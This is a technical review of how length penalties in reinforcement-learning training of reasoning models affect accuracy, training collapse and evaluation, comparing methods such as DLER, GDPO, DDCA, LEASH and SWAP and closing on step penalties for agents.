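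The run that mostly kept its accuracy did so only on MATH500. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, about as low as that of the collapsed designs. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it fell from nine correct answers to three. Its MATH500 accuracy may also have been heading for the same drop as in the other runs. Across all five runs, MATH500 accuracy stayed near 88% as responses shortened to about 2,500 tokens, dropped to about 83% near 1,800, and was below 70% under 1,500. That run finished at 2,255 tokens, with its accuracy already falling.

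Across the whole study, Lee and colleagues count eight collapses in the eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and one in the other six. That makes 14 cases, not 11. Repeated seeds might explain the difference, but the published results don't break down the counts.

Their remedy is ACOER, short for Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. Wrong answers get no length term, and a correct answer gets

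R = 1 + α × log(1 + 5(1 − L/B)) / log 6

The budget B is 85% of the running average length of correct answers, with a floor of 512 tokens. The weight α starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more over 100 steps.

After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction. On OlympiadBench it matched the original 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens, and on AIME 2025 it solved 11 problems instead of nine. However, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the MATH500 difficulty scale. Part of the reduction in tokens didn't require a length term, since GRPO with a correctness-only reward shortened MATH500 answers by 26% with no loss of accuracy.

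This is the best result in the study, but it comes from one run, and two runs of the previous design had opposite outcomes. The printed formula can't be exactly what Lee and colleagues ran, because its logarithm is undefined for any correct answer of 1.2 × B tokens or more, a threshold only 2% above the running average. Adjusting α also has less effect than it appears to, because GRPO's division cancels α in every group where all the answers are correct.

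Stopping training early would have been simpler. At step 400, the run with a weight of 0.01 scored 87.8% using 2,879 tokens. ReCut, a published design that later collapsed, scored 87.6% using 2,487 tokens.

### Problems with the explanation

Lee and colleagues blame the length term on wrong answers. In their account, it gives long mistakes a lower reward than short ones, so the policy learns to stop reasoning early. But the formula they print for a wrong answer is

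R = −β × (1 − L/8,192)

With β = 0.1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens gets −0.015, so the longer mistake is penalized less. The appendix lists the same formula for all three weights, but its proof assumes the reverse. If the printed formula is right, the term worked against the collapse. That would fit the timing, since the run with the largest weight collapsed last, though one run per weight can't establish a trend.

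GRPO-LEAD, another design in the study, also undermines the explanation. As printed, its formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, yet it still ended at 55.8% with 1,005 tokens. Of the collapsed designs whose formulas Lee and colleagues print, only the plain linear penalty gives longer wrong answers a lower reward, and it ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

They also argue that all-wrong groups cause explosive updates, because the standard deviation approaches zero as the wrong answers become similar in length, which they claim makes the advantages grow without limit. But the advantages are bounded. With two rollouts, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantage is always 1 in size. In a group of sixteen, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. The problem is instead that a trivial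 difference in length can get as much weight as a large one. With two rollouts, wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get the same ±1 as wrong answers of 1,000 and 5,000.

That fault probably does more damage among correct answers. Even on a problem that the model solves only 20% of the time, fewer than 3% of groups of sixteen answers are all wrong, while all-correct groups are common on easy problems. Every collapsed design whose formula is printed also gave shorter correct answers a higher reward. This reading accounts for the collapse at a weight of zero, which Lee and colleagues treat as a separate, random failure. They didn't test this reading directly, for example by discarding all-correct groups.

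Leaving wrong answers out of the length term is still a sound rule, since it avoids favouring the shortest answer in a group where every answer is wrong. Li, Lou and colleagues also tried a penalty that lowers the reward for long wrong answers, taken from the earlier reasoning model Kimi-k1.5. Training collapsed, and they did not report the results.

### Changing the optimiser instead

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the lost accuracy to three faults in the training algorithm, not to the penalty. DLER ("Doing Length Penalty Right") is NVIDIA's training recipe for use with a truncation limit. They set the limit at 4,000 tokens and trained the 1.5B and 7B DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on 40,000 competition problems.

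Truncation makes the rewards noisier. Before training began, cutting the limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the average variance within a group from 0.29 to 0.40. Liu and colleagues argue that this biases GRPO's advantages, so they still subtracted the group's mean but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 problems. The 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under GRPO, but with the new division it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar length. The experiment is better evidence than the proof in the appendix, which treats the average reciprocal of the standard deviation as if it increased with the standard deviation.

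The next problem was entropy collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few outputs. GRPO clipped only about 1% of tokens, but these were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit on the probability ratio to 1.28 kept more of these tokens in the update, and entropy no longer collapsed.

The model also learned nothing from many groups. At the start, all sixteen answers earned a reward of 0 on nearly half the problems, mostly because every answer ran over the limit. Later, all sixteen earned a reward of 1 on about 40% of problems. DLER discards both kinds of group and draws new problems until the batch is full. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they shortened quickly and then grew again to use the available length.

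Across five test sets, the full recipe cut the average answer length by 69% for the 7B model, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and by 77% for the 1.5B model. Both models became more accurate on all five sets, although the 7B model improved only from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024.

Li, Lou and colleagues retested the released DLER 7B model and found that it did worse than the original model on the hardest problems. It scored 49.5% on AIME 2024, against 52.4% for the original, and 35.6% on AIME 2025, against 39.4%, but it did better than the original on two easier sets. They also trained the original model with GRPO and no length term, and the resulting model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, 7.6 points more than DLER. The two trained models had different training lengths and settings, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the length limit reduced accuracy.

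Results also depend on the training problems. When Liu and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a stronger model, answers became 54% shorter but AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspected that public training problems were too easy for it. They repaired the model without further training by keeping the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7%, and answers were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

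DLER and the collapse experiments conflict less than their diagnoses suggest. Truncation gives the model no incentive to shorten answers already within the limit, and DLER discards groups in which every answer is correct anyway. Liu and colleagues also ran their recipe with other length terms, including L1-Max and LASER, and found that each moved the model to a different trade-off between accuracy and length without improving on truncation overall. But truncation, L1-Max and LASER all give wrong answers a reward of 0 at any length, so the experiment doesn't show that a better optimiser would make it safe to penalise wrong answers for length.

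### Using the savings for more attempts

Shorter answers let a developer sample more of them in the same time. Liu and colleagues measured this on AIME 2024 with one H100 GPU. They reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

| Model | Attempts | At least one correct | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B | 1 | 55.4% | 93 |
| Original 7B | 16 | 83.3% | 221 |
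| DLER 7B | 1 | 55.6% | 24 |
| DLER 7B | 16 | 75.2% | 34 |
| DLER 7B | 256 | 83.3% | 85 |

The DLER model produced 256 answers in less time than the original model took for one. Liu and colleagues report a 28-point gain in accuracy by comparing those 256 attempts with the original's single attempt. A user would get this gain only if they could identify the correct answer, for example by running tests on a program.

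At 16 attempts per problem, the original model solved 83.3% of problems and DLER solved 75.2%. DLER's answers were apparently less varied, so extra samples added less. DLER needed 256 attempts to match the original's 16. At the average lengths on AIME 2024, those 256 answers come to about 827,000 tokens, compared with about 212,000 for the original's 16. A developer who pays by the token would spend almost four times as much for the same coverage, but the wait would be less than half as long. The 1.5B model needed 128 attempts to match 64 from its original, but it used less than half the tokens and finished in 52 seconds instead of 229.

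### Keeping length and correctness apart

Several methods change how the length term enters the advantage. GDPO, by much the same NVIDIA team, normalises each reward separately before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, start from a loss of information. Suppose correctness and length each earn 0 or 1, and a group has two rollouts. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives them −1 and +1 again, although the better rollout now satisfies both aims. GDPO gives −2 and +2 in that case. (The paper calls GRPO's merging of different cases "reward collapse", which is a different matter from the collapse of a model's reasoning.)

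GDPO applies the weight on length after the normalisation:

A = A_correct + w × A_length

The division can therefore no longer cancel w. But separate normalisation makes a poorly designed length reward more dangerous, because length gets a full-sized advantage in every group. Suppose only the shortest and longest of the earlier answers (400, 600, 1,000 and 2,600 tokens) are correct. With w = 1 and a linear length reward paid to every answer, the long correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 1.68 = −0.68, which is lower than the wrong 600-token answer's −1 + 0.64 = −0.36. GRPO with the linear penalty from the start of this section would have given the long correct answer about +0.82.

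The published experiments used a simpler length reward of 1 for each answer within 4,000 tokens. Results for the 7B DeepSeek model show that the reward's effect depends heavily on which answers receive it. Before training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit.

| Length reward goes to | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
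|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer within the limit | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct answers within the limit | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Restricting the length reward to correct answers helped about as much as switching to GDPO, and combining the two worked best. Lowering the weight of the unrestricted reward was a poor substitute. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference to how many answers exceeded the length limit, and the constraint clearly loosened only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to write less much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems.

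DRPO, short for Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization, never assigns a correct answer a negative weight. It raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones in separate parts of the objective, and length affects only the first part. Each correct answer gets the weight

w = exp(r/λ) / mean of exp(r/λ), where r = 1 − L/L_max

and the mean runs over the correct answers. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens and λ = 1, the four correct answers from the opening example get weights of 1.18, 1.12, 1.02 and 0.68. The longest still counts as a success. At λ = 0.1 its weight falls to 0.009, so a strong length preference can make a correct answer almost irrelevant, but it can't turn it into a mistake.

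Li and colleagues report that DRPO shortened a 1.5B model's answers on GSM8K by 77% with a 1.1% loss in performance, while the next-best method shortened them by 68% with a 4.3% loss. DRPO also replaces GRPO's objective with one from the group's earlier work that had beaten GRPO on accuracy, so some of its advantage over GRPO-based methods may come from that change.

DDCA, short for Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage, keeps an ordinary advantage for correctness and subtracts a separate one for length. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, define it in three steps:

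1. For each correct answer, take the sigmoid of its standardised length, as in Arora and Zanette's relative penalty.
2. Subtract the average of that value over the other correct answers.
3. Multiply by the share of the group that is correct, then by a coefficient β.

Wrong answers get a length advantage of 0. In the all-correct group from the opening example, with β = 0.2, the longest answer gets about −0.10 instead of −1.68. If the group also contained four wrong answers, the same long answer would get 0.57 − 0.05 = 0.52. Multiplying by the share of correct answers weakens the penalty on hard problems.

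On four mathematics test sets, DDCA brought the 1.5B DeepSeek model to 68.5% average accuracy with 4,908 tokens. The same training without a length term reached 68.1% with 6,061 tokens. GRPO with a linear penalty used slightly fewer tokens than DDCA, 4,747, but averaged only 64.6%. On GSM8K, it cut answers to 421 tokens and scored 5 points lower than the original model.

Peng and colleagues leave wrong answers out of the baseline, arguing that these answers, which carry no length penalty, would lower it and make the penalty on correct answers too harsh. But when they put them back in, MATH500 answers grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973 and accuracy barely changed, so including wrong answers weakened the penalty. The share-of-correct factor has clearer support, since removing it lowered AIME 2025 accuracy from 26.5% to 21.9%.

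Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³, multiplies the reward instead of adding to it:

R = correct / (1 + α × L / mean L)

Here the mean covers the whole group. For rewards of 0 and 1, this again penalizes only correct answers. Multiplication matters when rewards are continuous, as in chat training, because a poor answer then gains little from being short. Li and colleagues use a short trial at the start of training to find the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. This gave 0.33 for mathematics. All-correct groups do not meet this condition unless every answer has the same length, so GR³ discards them.

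The 7B model reached 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, while GRPO without a length term reached 57.1% with 11,079. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GR³ scored 41.6% against GRPO's 42.4%, with about a third fewer tokens. The same study found that restricting the penalty to correct answers did not prevent a loss of accuracy. After 800 steps with Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty, a 1.5B model scored 60.5% on MATH500 at α = 0.2 and 76.0% at α = 0.01, compared with 87.2% for GRPO alone. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to standardising length, which exaggerates tiny differences on easy problems. GRPO's own division by the standard deviation of rewards would add to the effect.

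### An order of choices

These results suggest settling the structure of the reward before its size:

1. Give all wrong answers the same reward, whatever their length. This costs nothing and removes any incentive to fail quickly.
2. Decide whether a ceiling is enough. If it is, use truncation with DLER's changes to the optimiser. The pressure to shorten stops once answers fit within the limit.
3. If answers should keep getting shorter, take the length term out of GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. DDCA is the simplest of the tested ways to do this. Another is to discard all-correct groups, as GR³ does, but this gives up the easy problems on which shortening is safest.
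4. Only then tune the price. Under standard GRPO, a lower coefficient may change very little.
5. Save checkpoints often and keep the best one, because most of the saving can arrive well before the collapse.

Removing the division, as Arora and Zanette did, can cause problems when the reward has other parts. In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Standard GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, but GRPO without the division never did.

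### Curves that warn of collapse

Total reward is a poor warning of collapse, because the reward gained from shorter answers can hide lost accuracy. The developer should plot correctness and length separately and watch how fast length falls. Between steps 200 and 400, MATH500 answers shortened by 24% to 42% in the four runs that Lee and colleagues saw collapse, and by 9% in the run that didn't. Accuracy was still between 86.8% and 88.6% in all five. A rapid drop in length doesn't prove failure, since the stable run also shortened by 24% between steps 600 and 800, but it is a reason to test more often. Lee and colleagues tested every 200 steps, and accuracy fell by 21 points in the worst interval.

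The test problems need to include some that are harder than the training set. In the run that stayed stable, the model lost 4.4 points on MATH500 but 22 on OlympiadBench.

The share of groups with identical rewards is another signal of collapse. Lee and colleagues report that it stayed below 35% in stable runs, while in collapsing runs it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. These thresholds come from one small model and won't carry over to truncation, under which nearly half the groups may have identical rewards from the start. Plotting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately helps, because an increase in all-correct groups can mean progress, while an increase in all-wrong groups means the model is failing more problems.

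The longest answer in each batch can reveal problems that don't show up in the average. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model with GRPO and the unrestricted length reward, almost every answer stayed within the limit throughout training. But after about 400 steps, the longest answers began to grow sharply and correctness began to fall.

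## Adjusting the penalty to the problem and the step

Using the same penalty per token for every problem penalizes answers to hard problems too heavily. At 0.00002 per token, a 500-token answer to a simple sum loses 0.01 in reward, while a 12,000-token answer to a competition problem loses 0.24, even if it needed every token. A developer can lower the penalty on hard problems, or apply it only to the parts of an answer that seem unnecessary.

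### Prices based on the solve rate

GRPO already samples several rollouts per problem, so the share that are correct, called the solve rate, gives a free estimate of difficulty. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, multiply the price by this rate:

R = correct − β × L × max(p, 1/K)

Here p is the solve rate, K is the number of rollouts, L is the length of the rollout and β is the base price. The floor of 1/K keeps a small charge on problems that the model never solves. With 16 rollouts and β = 0.00002, two problems would compare as follows:

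| | Solved 15 times in 16 | Solved twice in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 0.0000188 | 0.0000025 |
| Charge for 2,000 extra tokens | 0.0375 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation of correctness | 0.242 | 0.331 |
| Charge after GRPO's division | 0.155 | 0.015 |

The penalty is 7.5 times as large for the easy problem as for the hard one, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises that ratio to about ten.

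When all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the penalty's weight, as it does with other length penalties. Even the tiny minimum weight therefore acts at full strength when all sixteen rollouts fail. Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO and set β to 0.0000001, so 10,000 tokens reduce the reward by at most 0.001. If they used the usual division, their penalty did almost nothing in mixed groups and acted at full strength in unanimous ones, more like a switch than a gradually adjusted penalty.

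Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, deliberately switch on the length penalty only when all eight rollouts are correct, and apply it only to rollouts longer than the group's median. This avoids penalising length on problems the model hasn't mastered, but it confines the penalty to all-correct groups, where GRPO's division by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences in reward.

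*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales the length penalty on correct answers by the solve rate but applies the full penalty to wrong answers. If a problem is solved twice in sixteen attempts, a long wrong answer receives eight times the penalty of an equally long correct one. The penalty applies only in a buffer zone just below the maximum length, so it doesn't encourage especially short wrong answers. *PACE* (2026) combines a penalty based on the solve rate with a protected opening stretch of reasoning.

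A solve rate measures how reliably the model answers, not how many tokens the problem needs. A model may get a long multiplication right every time and still use 1,500 tokens. It may solve another problem 15 times in 16 because it checks its work, in which case the heaviest penalty falls on those checks. Solve rates are also noisy when estimated from small groups of rollouts. With four rollouts, a problem that the model solves half the time will look either perfectly easy or impossible one time in eight.

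Xiang and colleagues report that their method roughly halved the token use of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. But a model trained with Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, whose strength doesn't depend on the solve rate, had a ratio of 4.57. The two models had different starting points, so the comparison is rough.

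A higher ratio also doesn't mean that hard problems received more computation. Token use fell by about half on every test set, including the competition problems. *CODA* (2026) similarly objects that ASRR, another penalty based on the solve rate, suppresses length without reallocating computation between easy and hard problems.

### LEASH: a price that follows a target length

Instead of setting a price, a developer can set a target length and let the training software find the price. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, treat the target as a constraint on the average answer and adjust a multiplier, λ, after each update:

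1. The developer chooses a target length, T.
2. The policy generates rollouts, and each one receives the reward clip(c − λ × max(0, L/T − 1), −1, 1), where c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy while λ stays fixed.
4. The software averages L/T − 1 over the batch, multiplies the result by a step size and adds it to λ, which must stay between 0 and 1.

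For the smaller of their two models, Li, Ma and colleagues used a target of 4,000 tokens, a starting λ of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005. If the batch averages 9,000 tokens, the average excess is 1.25 times the target and λ rises to 0.10625. If the average later falls to 3,000, λ drops by 0.00125 with each update. At λ = 0.1, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens earns 0.9. Every wrong answer earns −1 whatever its length, because the clip stops the reward from going lower.

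The maximum in step 2 makes the penalty one-sided. Without it, answers below the target would earn a bonus for being short.

In the published run, λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. Over the run, the average training answer fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, which is half the target. Answers earn no extra reward for going below the target, so the extra shortening needs another explanation. Penalising the longest answers may have made all answers shorter, or training on correctness may have shortened them by itself.

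LEASH also keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so any λ above zero has practically the same effect in an all-correct group.

The table gives average results on four sets of competition problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The fixed runs kept λ constant.

| Model | Target | Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | original model | 33.1% | 15,727 | |
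| 1.5B | 4,000 | fixed | 31.5% | 6,635 | −57.8% |
| 1.5B | 4,000 | adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 | −62.7% |
| 4B | none | original model | 75.5% | 19,553 | |
| 4B | 12,000 | fixed | 73.5% | 15,953 | −18.4% |
| 4B | 12,000 | adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 | −26.2% |
| 4B | 8,000 | fixed | 69.9% | 12,072 | −38.3% |
| 4B | 8,000 | adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 | −38.4% |

The abstract reports a 60% reduction across both models, but only the 1.5B model achieved it. The stronger 4B model achieved a 26% reduction with accuracy about one point lower, or 38% with accuracy 5.5 points lower. Adjusting λ helped at two of the three targets and made almost no difference at the tightest one.

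LEASH adapts its penalty to the stage of training, but it applies the same target and multiplier to every problem, so an answer that needs 12,000 tokens still receives a larger penalty than one that needs 4,000. Li, Ma and colleagues list adapting the target to problem difficulty as future work.

### Moving the limit with difficulty

*The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) sets a token target that rises with a problem's estimated difficulty D, which ranges from 0 to 1. It draws the target at random between L_max × (D − 0.1) and L_max × D. If L_max is 8,000 tokens and difficulty is one minus the solve rate, a problem solved 15 times in 16 gets a target of at most 500 tokens, and one solved twice in 16 gets a target between 6,200 and 7,000 tokens.

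Difficulty-aware DLER does the same with a hard cutoff. Liu and colleagues took the models they had already trained with a 4,000-token limit and trained them for another 150 steps. Problems with a solve rate above 0.5 had a limit of 2,000 tokens, while harder ones kept the 4,000-token limit. When a problem goes from seven correct rollouts in sixteen to nine, the reward for a correct 3,000-token answer drops from 1 to 0.

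Average length across five test sets fell from 2,466 tokens to 2,106 for the 1.5B model and from 2,405 to 2,167 for the 7B model. Accuracy mostly held, although the 7B model's fell from 55.6% to 53.9% on AIME 2024.

Answers shortened more on AIME 2024 than on the easier MATH problems, by 19% compared with 10% for the 1.5B model and by 11% compared with 9% for the 7B model. One likely reason is that MATH answers already averaged about 1,650 tokens, so the new limit seldom affected them. Liu and colleagues don't report a run with 150 more steps at the old limit, so it's unclear how much of the change came from lowering the limit.

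### Charging only the wasted tokens

Even when a length penalty is set correctly for a problem, it penalizes a useful step and a tenth repetition alike. Several methods are designed to detect the repetition.

**Text after the first correct answer.** In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues search the reasoning for the known answer and penalise the share of tokens after its first appearance. If a correct rollout has 1,000 tokens and first states the answer at token 400, the penalty is 0.6. Wrong rollouts receive no penalty. If a rollout makes an error and then corrects it, the penalty covers only the text after the correction.

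This protects a check that finds an error, but the policy must choose whether to check before the result is available. Suppose its first answer is right 90% of the time, and a check that doubles the length would catch every error. With the check, nine rollouts in ten earn 0.5 and the tenth earns 1, for an average of 0.55. Without the check, the average is 0.90. The reward therefore favours skipping the check, even though this lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%. Rakotonirina and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 1, but in this example checking raises the average reward only if the weight is below about 0.22.

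Because the penalty is a share of the whole rollout, the policy can also reduce it by stating the answer later. If 600 tokens of checking follow the answer, stating it at token 1,400 instead of 400 halves the penalty, even though the rollout is twice as long.

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the sentence where the final answer first appears, called the reasoning anchor, and treats everything after it as waste. It distinguishes checks on intermediate steps, which usually come before the anchor, from repeated checks of a finished answer. On MATH500, the 1.5B DeepSeek model's first complete answer matched its final one 95.8% of the time. Waste made up roughly 40% of the reasoning in both correct and wrong responses.

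The remaining 4.2% is larger than many of the accuracy differences in this literature. Some of those changed answers are corrections, which a model would lose if it learned to stop at its first answer. Finding the anchor is also hard, because the right number can appear by coincidence in the problem or in an intermediate step. Chang and colleagues trained a separate model to find it. That model chose the exact sentence in 66.4% of 500 manually verified cases, and most of its misses were only slightly early or late.

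**Repeated reflection.** Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, count words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Their method, ARLCP (Adaptive Reflection and Length Coordinated Penalty), uses the reward

R = correct × (1 − a × f(reflection words) − (0.2 − a) × f(length))

where f is the sigmoid that Arora and Zanette use, computed over the correct rollouts. The weight a is 0.05 for an answer with up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for one with 41 to 80, and 0.15 above that. The maximum penalty is always 0.2, so a difficult problem doesn't get a lower price. More of the price falls on reflection instead.

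Yu and colleagues justify this by showing that answers with more reflection words are more often wrong. But harder problems alone could explain both the extra reflection words and the errors, as with long answers. Counting words is also a crude way to measure waste, because "alternatively" may introduce the approach that works, and a policy can stop writing "wait" but keep repeating itself.

On the 1.5B DeepSeek model, ARLCP raised average accuracy by 5.8 points and shortened answers by 53.1%. With both weights fixed at 0.1, the figures were 5.5 points and 47.5%, so varying the weights contributed little. The reflection term seems more important, since a length penalty alone shortened answers by 58.1% but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

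**Steps that make little progress.** Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide each response into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, they measure the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A step's gain is the increase since the previous step. Their method, SWAP (Step-wise Adaptive Penalization), then works out a penalty for the whole response:

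P = λ × (L − median length of correct answers) / (median length of correct answers)

Responses at or below the median pay nothing. For longer ones, SWAP divides P among the steps in proportion to exp(−gain/τ), where τ controls how sharply the charge concentrates on steps with low gains. Take a correct answer of 1,400 tokens in a group with a median of 1,000, with λ and τ both set to 1. The total penalty is 0.4:

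| Step | Gain | Share of the penalty | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 0.1 | 38% | 0.15 |
| Finds the key equation | 1.5 | 9% | 0.04 |
| Checks the equation | 0 | 42% | 0.17 |
| Solves it | 1.3 | 11% | 0.05 |

The check receives the largest penalty because it confirmed something the model already had right. A step that rules out a tempting wrong approach would also look unproductive. SWAP partly protects the setup by crediting each token with the rewards of later steps, but this doesn't help a final check, because no steps follow it.

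Li, Li and colleagues found that the weight on these step rewards had to be set carefully. On MATH500, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 shortened answers from 3,374 tokens to 1,868 while accuracy stayed above 87.5%. Above about 0.4, accuracy on AIME fell sharply. Smaller steps also reduced accuracy, which on MATH500 was 83.6% with 150 tokens per step and 86.5% with 350.

### Comparing whole accuracy-token curves

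Developers can compare methods with an accuracy-token curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the token limit. One accuracy figure and one average length aren't enough to tell which method is better, because a method may save tokens by giving up accuracy. To draw the curve, the developer samples answers with a generous token limit and records the length and correctness of each. For every smaller limit t, the curve gives the share of all answers that are correct and shorter than t. Easy and hard test sets need separate curves, since a saving on one can hide a loss on the other.

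Rakotonirina and colleagues summarize this curve by the area under it. In their formula, a correct answer of L tokens contributes 1 − L/t_max, and any answer longer than t_max contributes nothing. With t_max at 5,000, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens contributes 0.8 and one of 4,000 tokens contributes 0.2. The area therefore penalizes length linearly, and t_max sets the penalty per token.

The published areas can't have come from the printed formula, which never gives an area greater than the accuracy. The original Qwen3-1.7B has a published area of 65.4 but an average accuracy of 50.9%. Reporting the full curve avoids this confusion and doesn't require an exchange rate.

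The range of token limits tested is just as important. Xiang and colleagues tested budgets only up to 4,096 tokens, which cut off many long answers to hard problems. Their trained model did much better than the original at 1,024 tokens on MATH500, but this doesn't show how the two compare when both have room to finish. Chang and colleagues found that, with an 8,192-token limit, an average of 23% of the 1.5B model's unfinished responses on four test sets already contained the correct answer, so a penalty can raise such a model's measured accuracy just by making it finish sooner.

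The comparison also needs a control like Arora and Zanette's run at α = 0, with the same starting model, problems and number of steps but no length penalty. SWAP's experiments on the 1.5B DeepSeek model come close to this:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
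| Penalty concentrated on steps with low gains | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Almost two-thirds of SWAP's reduction in tokens, and most of its gain in accuracy, came without a length penalty. The step rewards probably don't explain the reduction either, since plain GRPO also shortened answers to around 5,500 tokens during training. Concentrating the penalty saved an average of 1,190 more tokens than spreading it evenly, but led to a lower score on AIME 2025 (23.3% versus 25.4%).

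ARLCP started from the same model and used the same training problems. Its comparisons include no run without a penalty, so much of its 5.8-point gain could have come from reinforcement learning itself. The LEASH tables also omit this control. Xiang and colleagues compared their model with public checkpoints that other groups had trained on different data with different settings. They say they lacked the resources for matched runs.

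As a control, Rakotonirina and colleagues trained a model with a 16,000-token limit, which they consider equivalent to no length penalty. On programming and long-document questions, this model scored slightly higher than every model trained with a stricter length penalty.

A developer should also draw a curve across checkpoints, because the choice of stopping point can make the same method look free or expensive. Li, Duo and colleagues published four points from one run on MiMo-7B-RL:

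| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

They then tried to recover lost accuracy on another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by switching the penalty off after 15 steps. Those steps had shortened its answers by 21%. After 145 steps without the penalty, accuracy had recovered, but answers were only 10% shorter than the original. After a second round of both stages, accuracy was more than a point above where it began, and answers were only 3% shorter than the original.

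## Rewarding speed

A user waiting for an answer cares about time as well as tokens, but "faster" can mean three things. A model can take fewer steps, finish sooner by the clock, or produce something that is itself fast, such as a program that runs quickly. Rewarding one of these can make another worse. An agent (a model that works through a task with tools) may finish sooner by starting ten searches at once, even though it takes more steps in total. A model may also need an hour of reasoning to write a program that runs in a millisecond.

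### Fewer steps

For an agent, a step is usually one action, such as a tool call, together with the reasoning before it. Reinforcement learning has two standard ways to favour fewer steps. Discounting multiplies the final reward by a factor γ for each step, so a success after T steps receives γ^T and a failure receives 0. A per-step penalty subtracts a fixed amount c for each step, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

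Suppose a quick attempt has a 60% chance of success after 10 steps, and a careful one has a 90% chance after 60. Their average rewards are:

| Setting | Quick attempt | Careful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.99 | 0.543 | 0.492 |
| Discount of 0.999 | 0.594 | 0.848 |
| Charge of 0.02 per step | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Charge of 0.002 per step | 0.58 | 0.78 |

With discounting, the attempts tie when γ^50 = 0.6/0.9, or γ ≈ 0.992. With a per-step penalty, they tie at 0.006. A small change in the discount has a large effect, since 0.99 halves a reward every 69 steps and 0.999 every 693. A discount that suits 50-step tasks can also make longer ones almost worthless. At 0.99, a success after 500 steps earns less than 0.01.

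A penalty on each step can make giving up the better choice. If an agent needs 20 more steps, at a penalty of 0.02 each, for a 30% chance of a reward of 1, continuing is worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 on average, while stopping is worth 0. The steps it has already taken don't matter, because their penalty applies either way. Stopping is the right decision if saving a step is really worth a fiftieth of a success. But if the developer only meant the penalty as a mild push towards brevity, the agent learns to abandon tasks that it would have solved 30% of the time. The danger is greatest early in training, when success rates are low. If the agent learns to quit hard tasks at that stage, it stops producing the long attempts from which it could have learned to solve them.

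A penalty for ending without a success can offset this. If the penalty is 0.5, stopping earns −0.5 and continuing earns 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.45, so the agent should continue. In this example, any penalty above one-third makes continuing the better choice.

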